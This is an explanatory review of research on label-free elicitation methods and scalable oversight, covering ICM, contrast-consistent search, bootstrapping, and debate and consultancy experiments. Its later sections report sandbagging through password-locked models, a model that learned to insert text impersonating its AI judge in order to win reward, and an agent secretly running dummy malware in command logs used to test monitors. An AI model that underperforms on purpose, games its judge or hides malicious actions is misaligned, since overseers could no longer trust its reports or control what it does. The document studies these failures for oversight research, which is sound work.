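### How close ICM came to ground truth

The earlier school maths result was one of four comparisons. Each column of the table shows a Llama model's percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on a different source of labels.

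| Task | ICM | GPT-4o | Ground truth | Human annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K: is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 | – |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.2 | – | 65.5 |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 | – |

The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the groups of answers that ICM had to label consistently came from the true labels. On Alpaca, each human training label came from one annotator, while the test answers were majority votes among four people. The 2.5-point advantage amounts to about 23 of the 933 test questions.

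The blog task comes closest to supervising a model that is better than people. Five annotators averaged 60% on 100 test pairs, so the model trained on ICM's labels beat them by about 20 points. With the annotators as the weak supervisor, PGR would be 0.96, although training used none of their labels. The model had much of this ability before training. When Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the task, the untrained model reached about 75% with no examples and about 78% with many correctly labelled ones. On those figures, the untrained model has a PGR of about 0.8.

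Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a faster version of ICM, which trains the model on part of the data and relabels the rest, so the examples don't all have to fit into one prompt. It labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to one sentence, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. The two assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

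This is the strongest evidence that the approach works outside small benchmarks, but the scores came from the production reward model of Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison measures how highly another model rated each assistant. The unsupervised reward model was also less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, the human-supervised model scored 66% while most of the other models were near chance. The unsupervised model beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, which matters when good labels are expensive.

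To test whether any labels of about the right accuracy would do on such easy tasks, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. They then used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels always worked substantially better, so accuracy alone can't explain the result. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own concept of the task.

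Random errors did less harm than a weak supervisor's errors in the 2023 linear-classifier experiments, but here they did more harm than the model's own errors. The two results are probably compatible, because a student learns a wrong rule from a weak supervisor's consistent mistakes, while ICM's mistakes are ones the model tends to make anyway. A prompt also holds far fewer examples than a training set, so random errors are less likely to cancel out.

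### Random labels and bootstrapping

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues reported that much simpler methods do nearly as well as ICM. The simplest puts a few examples from the task in the prompt and randomly labels half of them "True" and half "False". Although these labels contain no information about the right answers, the prompts recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with a prompt full of correctly labelled examples.

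On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within one point of a prompt with true labels. Four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. The examples probably help by showing the model what kind of question it faces and which words to answer with. Some of the gap between zero-shot and trained models therefore comes from zero-shot models getting the format wrong.

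Part of that misunderstanding came from a space at the end of the prompts in the ICM code, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels more. Results that use the original zero-shot figures as a baseline therefore overstate how much ability ICM elicited.

Random labels do have a limit. On GSM8K, they stalled at about 61%, while true labels in the prompt reached about 68%. To close the difference, the researchers used bootstrapping, in which a model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next:

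1. Ask the model to label some examples with no examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight of those predictions, half true and half false, into a prompt and label a new batch.
3. Put the new predictions into a longer prompt, with up to 128 examples, and use it to answer the test questions.

They also tried correcting the labels after each round to remove contradictions. For example, if two solutions to the same maths problem gave different answers, only the one the model rated more likely to be correct could keep the label "True". The table shows how much of the gap to ground truth the methods recovered. In the fine-tuning column, training starts from the untrained model, which relabels a new batch of data as it learns.

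| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistent labels | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Selecting only the model's most confident predictions for the next round added little. Enforcing consistency helped more. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with contradictions removed nearly matched fine-tuning on ground truth.

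These results cast doubt on the original explanation of why ICM works. Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of their score, because removing the consistency rules often left the best results intact and mainly made failures more common. The simpler methods never compute mutual predictability. Bootstrapping may still increase it indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones, but the computationally intensive search seems unnecessary on these datasets. In the original paper, ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points, even with CCS at its best layer and direction. But in a related test, a probe built on the idea of mutual predictability did only about as well as CCS, which makes it doubtful that mutual predictability explains ICM's advantage.

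Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require ground-truth labels. The search took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end chips, because each step checks every label found so far, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

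The ceiling for ICM and the simpler methods was not very high, because the original experiments trained on about 2,000 examples. When the follow-up used about 30,000, fine-tuning on ground truth improved by about 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly didn't improve or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Training on more ground-truth labels probably teaches the model something new, which its own labels can't do. Nobody has tested ICM at that size, but the effect on PGR could be large. In the earlier GSM8K example with a 60% supervisor, raising the ceiling by 10 points would lower PGR from 0.94 to 0.60, even if the student's accuracy stayed the same.

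In weak-to-strong experiments, it makes sense to run the simple methods first. If random labels in a prompt recover more than half of the gap, a student trained on weak labels could recover as much without learning anything from the supervisor's judgement. All of these figures come from favourable data, with balanced labels and a clear right answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and bootstrapping do worse on data without these advantages.

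### Coherence as a way to choose simple answers

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* tries to explain how such methods can work at all. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

This differs from ICM's mutual predictability only in that each answer depends on the ones before it rather than on all the others. Coherence is never positive, and −χ is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the simplest under the model.

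In the paper's example, 30% of people have mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. The other 70% have mustard or some other sauce on burgers, and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, split evenly over the four combinations at 17.5% each. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), but the most likely pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. Choosing the most coherent pair gives this answer, which answering each question separately would miss. Choosing for coherence helps if the correct answers fit together as one person's tastes do, but hurts otherwise.

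The theory then treats coherence as a form of regularization, a preference for simple explanations that stops a learner from fitting accidents in its data. For a set of answers that takes L bits to describe, checked against N randomly chosen questions with known answers,

|overall accuracy − accuracy on the N questions| ≤ √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

with probability at least 1 − δ. If N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, answers that take 100 bits to describe can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the known questions and the full set. For answers that take 1,000 bits, the limit is 32 points. Simple answers that do well on the questions people can check are more likely to do well on the rest.

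The bound depends on N, the number of labelled questions, so it guarantees nothing for ICM, which uses none. In place of labels, the theory relies on the supervision already contained in pretraining. The paper conjectures that, under conditions it specifies, maximising coherence alone would be equivalent to training on the pretraining examples with regularization, but it supports this only with a heuristic argument.

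What it does prove is that, among methods that prefer short descriptions, the best choice of model is the one closest to the process that generated the data. "Best" here means maximising a lower limit on accuracy in very unlucky cases, which is weaker than performing best in practice. The theory also depends on several assumptions:

- The order in which the model sees examples doesn't affect their joint probability. This is only roughly true of language models.
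- The pretrained model is a good approximation to the source of true answers.
- The true set of answers is more coherent, in the model's eyes, than a typical set it would produce.

The last assumption matters most for oversight. It allows the model to be wrong about many individual questions, as long as the true answers are more coherent overall. If a set of related misconceptions is more coherent than the truth, maximising coherence can select them instead.

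The experiments are small and show both a benefit and a risk. A one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answered 100 school maths problems, using its own answers to other problems as examples. Its accuracy rose from 25% to an average peak of 46%, then fell to 36% after 40 rounds. Meta reports 44% for the same model under a different test procedure, so the peak may be little more than what a good prompt achieves. In a setup the paper describes as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku went through 2,048 rounds on twelve scientific and four emotional questions. Its answers became more alike because it began answering the scientific questions emotionally too, describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

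The theory may also explain why bootstrapping works. A model that samples its answers one after another, each conditional on the previous ones, draws sets of answers in proportion to their joint probability, so coherent sets turn up more often. Shrivastava and colleagues' procedure is cruder, with only a few rounds, but it also tends to favor coherent sets.

### What people still decide

Wen and colleagues say openly that they ignore the weak supervisor, so their results are elicitation rather than a bypass. But they also call their approach a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, which makes it easier to mistake an ICM score for progress in supervision.

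People still influence the result, mainly through the wording of the task. The sentence about helpful, harmless and honest outputs specified which concept the Claude model should apply to 5,000 pairs of replies. Wording is an efficient way to control the model if it understands the words as people do, but it works poorly when people can recognise what they want without being able to describe it. This was the case in the poem test, where the instruction specified only the "better" poem.

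People also choose the questions and the candidate answers, and write the consistency rules. Even a rule that seems weak can matter. Without the rule that A can't be both better and worse than B, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label. A rule can also contain more information than its author realises. For example, "only one of these answers is correct" is a fact about the dataset, so confidently judging one answer correct also labels all the others incorrect.

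To train an assistant, Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution, a written list of principles. ICM would label which of two replies follows each principle better, and a reward model trained on those labels would guide the assistant. People would then need to check that the model interprets the principles as intended, which Wen and colleagues propose doing with other oversight techniques. Human judges would no longer label the examples, but they would still have to recognise a wrong interpretation, including on tasks where they can't tell which reply is right.

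## When the model's default concept is not the one wanted

Wen and colleagues designed their sun-poem test to make Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) fail. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model they used could surely have detected the word "sun", but nothing in the instruction indicated that the word mattered, so ICM did no better than guessing.

Even poor labels would have supplied that information. Suppose a careless reader who likes sun poems picks them only 60% of the time, and the model has a thousand other concepts that might explain the choices, such as rhyme or length, all unrelated to the sun and to each other. After 100 labels, "mentions the sun" fits about 60, but the best of the other concepts fits about 66 by luck. After 1,000 labels, "mentions the sun" fits about 600 and the best of the others about 550, so the labels would probably single out the right concept.

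A method that drops the supervisor also drops its information about which concept is wanted, even if the method is accurate on tasks where the model's default concept is the right one.

### Why consistency doesn't single out the truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has this problem in an extreme form. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that swapping the probabilities of a question's "Yes" and "No" versions reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. The swap can be made separately for each question, so 100 questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, all with the same loss. A single bit isn't enough to choose between them, as it would be if all the answers had to flip together.

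Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe with the best possible loss exists for any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant. The proof doesn't show that a simple linear probe could express every such feature, or that training would find such a probe. That depends on which features are prominent in the model's activations, so they ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. A probe that answers "positive" whenever the prompt ends in "Banana" satisfies the CCS objective perfectly. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews' actual sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods also did well at detecting the word: principal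 component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which sorts the examples into two clusters.

Real datasets don't contain a cue like that, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review. The researchers had chosen this verdict at random. The methods learned to predict Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

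A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

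These experiments show that the probes can miss the truth. They are weaker evidence that the probes found Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe in the second experiment could just be detecting whether two words in the prompt match.

Farquhar and colleagues' broader argument does concern beliefs, though. A model that predicts internet text well needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so adding more consistency rules won't necessarily exclude them. Supporters of CCS had hoped that only a few features would behave like truth, so that people could examine each one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. Nobody has counted them, so we don't yet know whether examining each one would be practical.

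Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability, the main part of ICM's score, as their answer to this problem. It favours labels that fit one concept but doesn't specify which one. It probably helps against most of the 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers, since labels with no pattern are hard to predict from one another. But labels that follow Alice's opinion or the sun rule have a very clear pattern.

A more explicit prompt can help, but someone has to know which prompt to use, and choosing one by its accuracy would require ground truth. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and ignore common myths made the probes more accurate. The effect was less consistent in other models.

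### Cues that are more salient than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic data. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried prompts with no examples, prompts with random labels, bootstrapping, and several new methods. They left out ICM because bootstrapping takes much less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

Their first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each school maths problem. They added a cue to one of the two, chosen at random, and asked Llama 3.1 8B which solution was more correct.

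| Cue | Change in accuracy for most methods |
| --- | --- |
| A professor gives the same answer | Drop of more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor does the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. They call it a sycophancy cue, after language models' tendency to agree with people.

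The model's trust in the professor would usually be sensible, but in this dataset the professor is right only half the time, and a label-free method cannot discover that. Weak labels could reveal it. If a supervisor ignores the professor and is 60% accurate, including when the professor is wrong, a hundred of its labels would agree with the truth more often than with the professor about 92% of the time, and 500 would almost always do so.

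This works only if the supervisor isn't misled by the same cue. If it copies the professor's answer on half the questions and labels the rest with 60% accuracy, its labels match the professor's answers 75% of the time but are correct only 55% of the time. A student that fits those labels well will learn to repeat the professor's answers.

Unlike the poem test, some of Canavan and colleagues' experiments named the wanted concept in the prompt to see whether that would be enough. They used LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

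The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, it matched the explicitness labels.

The LIAR result may partly reflect a lack of knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model lacks the facts to check every claim by a politician, but it can usually predict the politician's side from the wording. The result is still relevant to oversight, because on a hard question a model may be uncertain about the truth but confident about an easier concept, and a label-free signal may then pick up the easier concept.

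Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the distraction only on LIAR, and bootstrapping avoided it only on the news comments, so someone without labels could not have known which method to trust. The probes also had some help, because the researchers used true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true".

### Rare failures and questions without an answer

The standard benchmarks also tend to contain roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, but real data is often less balanced. For example, if people want to find the few cases in which an AI system breaks a rule, most of their examples will show it behaving well.

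CCS should have trouble with such data because it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" statements from each one. Suppose for simplicity that every true statement has a value of 1 along the model's truth direction and every false one has −1.

- **Half the claims are true.** The average is 0, so the values stay at 1 and −1.
- **All the claims are true.** The average is 1, so every value becomes 0 and the information about truth is gone.
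- **99 out of 100 are true.** The average is 0.98, so 99 values become 0.02 and one becomes −1.98. The variance along the truth direction falls to about 4% of what it was with balanced data.

In the last case the truth is still there, but many other features now vary more, so a lack of balance makes the truth less salient.

Canavan and colleagues' results only partly support this argument. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as the argument predicts. But when every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better, which the argument does not explain.

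The results were worse on a task closer to real oversight. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands written mostly by an AI agent, which was either doing its assigned job or secretly downloading and running dummy malware. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on easy labelled data, which scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

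Performance was already low on balanced data, so imbalance wasn't the only problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the paper, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the low performance to distracting features such as answer length.

Some questions have no definite answer, and a good method should be unsure about them. To test whether methods are, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured what share of the spread in the scores came from the maths problems. A method that was confident about maths and neutral about politics would get close to 100%, and one that treated the two alike would get 50%.

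Every method tested scored below 60%, although some were good at judging the maths. If the average score is the same for both kinds of question, a result below 60% means the variance of the political scores was at least two-thirds that of the maths scores. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS learned to tell the maths problems from the political claims, which is easy in such an artificial mixture. I give that failure less weight than the bootstrapping one because few real datasets would combine such different questions.

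### What easy labels and ensembles repaired

The researchers tried two ways to fix these problems. First, they added ground truth from an easier task by training a probe on labelled number comparisons, either alone or together with the CCS loss on the harder, unlabelled data. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would respond to the truth. They weighted each probe by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the number comparisons.

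The easy labels were most useful for detecting malicious commands with the 70B model, where the probe avoided the training set's imbalance by not using that set. The ensembles of PCA probes resisted political leaning on LIAR. Neither approach worked reliably across the datasets or fixed the overconfidence on political questions. Cluster-Norm, an earlier method designed to reduce the influence of distracting features, barely improved the accuracy of CCS or PCA when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

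Easy labels are likely to have limited effect because they can rule out a wrong concept only if it gives wrong answers on the easy questions. Number comparisons, for example, don't involve professors or political opinions, so they provide no evidence against relying on either. For the same reason, simple scenarios don't distinguish Christiano and colleagues' direct translator from their human simulator.

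Ensembles have a similar weakness. If most of the probes respond to political leaning, a consensus among them will too. PCA components at least point in different directions, which may be why ensembles of them did better on LIAR, but this advantage disappeared on the news comments.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their study doesn't show that weak supervision would have done better. A supervisor could also be misled by some of the same distractions. But weak labels do add a chance to notice the problem. Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss could fail without anyone knowing, because nobody would have the labels to check it.

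### A model that hides what it can do

A model might also deliberately give worse answers than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. It may then be choosing answers to mislead, not just applying the wrong concept by default.

Suppose a model could answer 85% of questions correctly but consistently answers as a weaker model would, and so gets 60% right. Its samples would agree on the weaker model's answers, its stated confidence would match the weaker model's, and its judgements could be as consistent as the weaker model's. Training on any of these signals would reinforce the underperformance.

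*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested how hard it is to detect sandbagging. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. One permitted method was a password lock, which makes a model perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular string. The researchers can verify that the model still has the ability by supplying the password. A blue team couldn't reliably work out which models were underperforming. Tests of the models' outputs alone failed because the red team's models imitated a weaker model effectively. Probes of the models' activations were more promising, but behaviours that the red team had trained into the models could mislead a naive probe.

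*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that prompting was unreliable at recovering the hidden ability directly, while training worked consistently. This is encouraging for elicitation in general, but it doesn't solve the problem for label-free signals, because training a model on its own dishonest answers doesn't push it to change them.

If such a model performs below the level of its supervisor, its predictions will differ from many of the weak labels, and training will push it to improve. Once it reproduces all the supervisor's labels, its PGR is 0 and the labels alone cannot push it further. Any further improvement would have to come from how training generalises or from better labels.

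The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. The red team directly trained the models to underperform, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes as an imperfect proxy for a model that underperforms strategically to achieve another goal. A strategic model might adapt its behaviour to the training.

### How often truth is the default

The best reply to this concern is that the concepts people want a model to learn may be salient in most of the cases that matter. People usually want a model to be truthful, helpful and correct, rather than to have a secret preference for the sun, and human writing is full of discussions about what is true and what helps.

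ICM works for many moral judgements, in addition to its results on maths, common misconceptions and the Claude assistant. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to four open models. On a collection of everyday moral judgements, it was at least 81% accurate with every model. On commonsense questions from a second benchmark, it raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B.

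The results were much weaker for utilitarian questions, in which people compare how good two outcomes are. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 52% to 60%, and Mistral 7B from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the difficulty of weighing consequences. Their example suggests that a model could also reason well about both outcomes but apply a different standard from the annotators. The prompt compares an afternoon of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle with one that tires him out enough to take a nap. The first question is which is more "useful", and the second is whether one is more "pleasant".

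ICM also had a lower error rate on statements about human rights (4.1%) than the pretrained models (12.0%) or the chat models (9.9%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measures whether a model affirms the same rights for every group of people. A method that labelled every statement "True" would make no errors, and giving everything the same label is a known way for ICM to fail.

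The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a way to think about concepts that are less salient. It considers a method that fits N correctly labelled questions and also prefers answers that the pretrained model finds coherent. If the wanted answers take b bits to describe using the model's probabilities, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4b + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

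With 10,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 80% accuracy for answers that take 100 bits to describe, but only 37% for answers that take 1,000. Guaranteeing 80% in the second case would take nearly 100,000 labels. The exact figures aren't predictions for real models, but it seems right that people need more labels to specify a concept that is less natural to the model.

The reply is probably correct for most everyday tasks, and label-free methods are a reasonable way to elicit abilities there. The reply is less convincing for the tasks that motivate weak-to-strong research. The task in LIAR was to judge factual correctness, which should be a salient concept, yet most methods still followed politics. The TruthfulQA result is more encouraging because ICM's labels favored the truth over popular misconceptions, but people had already corrected those misconceptions in writing.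 Where nobody has written down the right answer, the truth can differ from what a well-informed person would say, and none of these experiments tests which of the two a model would choose by default.

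## The same problem when a weak judge oversees debate, critique or advice

Research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, usually gives the weak supervisor help. Strong models offer advice, criticise an answer or argue with each other, and the supervisor then gives a verdict as the judge. Good help should produce better verdicts than the unaided labels in a weak-to-strong experiment, but the strong models can also use it to supply the answer themselves, with the judge only passing it on.

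### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed a way to test such help in 2021. Researchers call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts act as the weak supervisor and try to get reliable answers from the model without any expert input. The experts check the results only at the end, and their verdict serves as the ground truth.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in which published answers replaced the experts. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant before answering multiple-choice questions, but couldn't retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU and others from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes allowed for each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

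| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat its best solo score by about 10 points on both tasks, so they did more than repeat its answers. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from their own judgement. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, cleared the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. They were computing a consistency signal by hand, which a program could do without them. Bowman and colleagues suggest that these strategies could lead to more automatic methods.

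The experiment was also small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task, after the researchers dropped one person from each group who had scored far higher than the rest without help. It was somewhat easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, although their accuracy barely improved over time. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. The weighted vote was right on 81% of the MMLU questions where it reached its maximum confidence of 99%.

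### Two judges who both score 80%

Many later studies report that a judge with an adviser's help scores close to what the adviser scores alone. Suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly alone, an adviser answers 80 correctly, and the judge with the adviser's help also answers 80 correctly. At least two very different judges could have produced this apparent 20-point improvement.

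| | Right when the adviser is right (of 80) | Right when the adviser is wrong (of 20) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Judge who always repeats the adviser | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Judge who checks the adviser | 66 | 14 | 80 |

Removing the judge who always repeats the adviser would leave the 80% unchanged, so anyone who cites that figure as evidence of oversight is counting a bypass. The difference between the two judges would matter a great deal in training. If the adviser earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its answer, the first judge rewards all 20 mistakes and the second rewards only six.

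The 20 questions on which the adviser is wrong show the difference, because copying the adviser scores zero there. But they need to be read alongside the other 80, because a judge who rejected half of all advice at random would get 10 of the 20 right and only 40 of the 80. Useful oversight means rejecting bad advice more often than good, and the judge who checks does this, rejecting 70% of the wrong answers and 17.5% of the right ones.

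The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures this as the correlation between the judge's verdicts on the adviser's answers and whether those answers are correct. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0.47 for the judge who checks and, by convention, 0 for a judge who accepts everything.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report a result much like this example in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two likeliest answers with short explanations. People alone scored 28.4%, the model alone 37.7%, and people with the model's help 38.3%. Help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The questions the model got right made up only 38% of the set but account for about two-thirds of the overall gain, so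 most of the improvement came from people accepting good suggestions.

### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model.

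Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, mostly with judges weaker than the debaters. In some tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. On those tasks, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

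Debate beat consultancy, but the standard form of consultancy assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always deferred would score 50%, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. On the text-only tasks without an article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% by always deferring. The judges in the study found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

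Open debate adds an opponent who argues against the first model's chosen answer. Judges then did a bit worse when the first model was right and much better when it was wrong. Some of that change would occur even if the opponent merely confused the judge, since a judge who picked between the debaters at random would catch half of the first model's mistakes. But judges were still more accurate when the first model was right than when it was wrong. Overall, they did about as well as in open consultancy only when the judge was strong.

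### Recent results with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) asked people for their answers before and after a debate, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had done. This separates the effect of the debate from what the judge already believed. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

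Each debate had one model on each side, so people could not score well just by deferring to an AI. The final accuracy of 57.6% is modest for a choice between two answers. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. If that was the group size, random guessing would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The study provides stronger evidence that debate moves people away from mistaken beliefs than that people can reliably tell which debater is right.

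In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic reads a proposed answer to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and decides for itself whether to agree. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to judging right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from better judgement of wrong answers. This matters because *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges came from accepting a wrong answer.

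The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as consulting the judge. The transcripts suggest that these judges weren't just copying, since they did their own checking in more than 90% of the correct post-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. We would need the judge's accuracy on the cases the critic got wrong to tell whether this checking improved on the critic's verdicts.

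In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges did less of their own checking when a critic was present. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one. An extra opinion can lead a judge to do less work, even when that opinion is no better than the judge's own.

Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has time to learn its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, rewarding it with verdicts from the weaker Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. It did so in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training, and the judge increasingly accepted wrong answers. When they trained a critic alongside the model, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much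 longer.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training on ground truth. The paper reports this as 45% of the gap recovered, measured from the model trained without a critic. Weak-to-strong experiments instead measure the gap from the supervisor's own accuracy, which was 66.7% for this judge. On that basis, PGR is 0.76 with the critic and 0.56 without it, so most of the gain did not depend on debate. The stable MCC is stronger evidence for oversight, because it shows that the judge continued to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's replies. In early experiments without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more.

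### When the strong models settle the answer first

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with a cooperative discussion. Two strong advisers start with different answers, look for the source of their disagreement, and may adopt each other's answer. A weak judge then reads the discussion and answers the question. The table gives average accuracy on difficult exam questions.

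| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Judge after a cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.6% |

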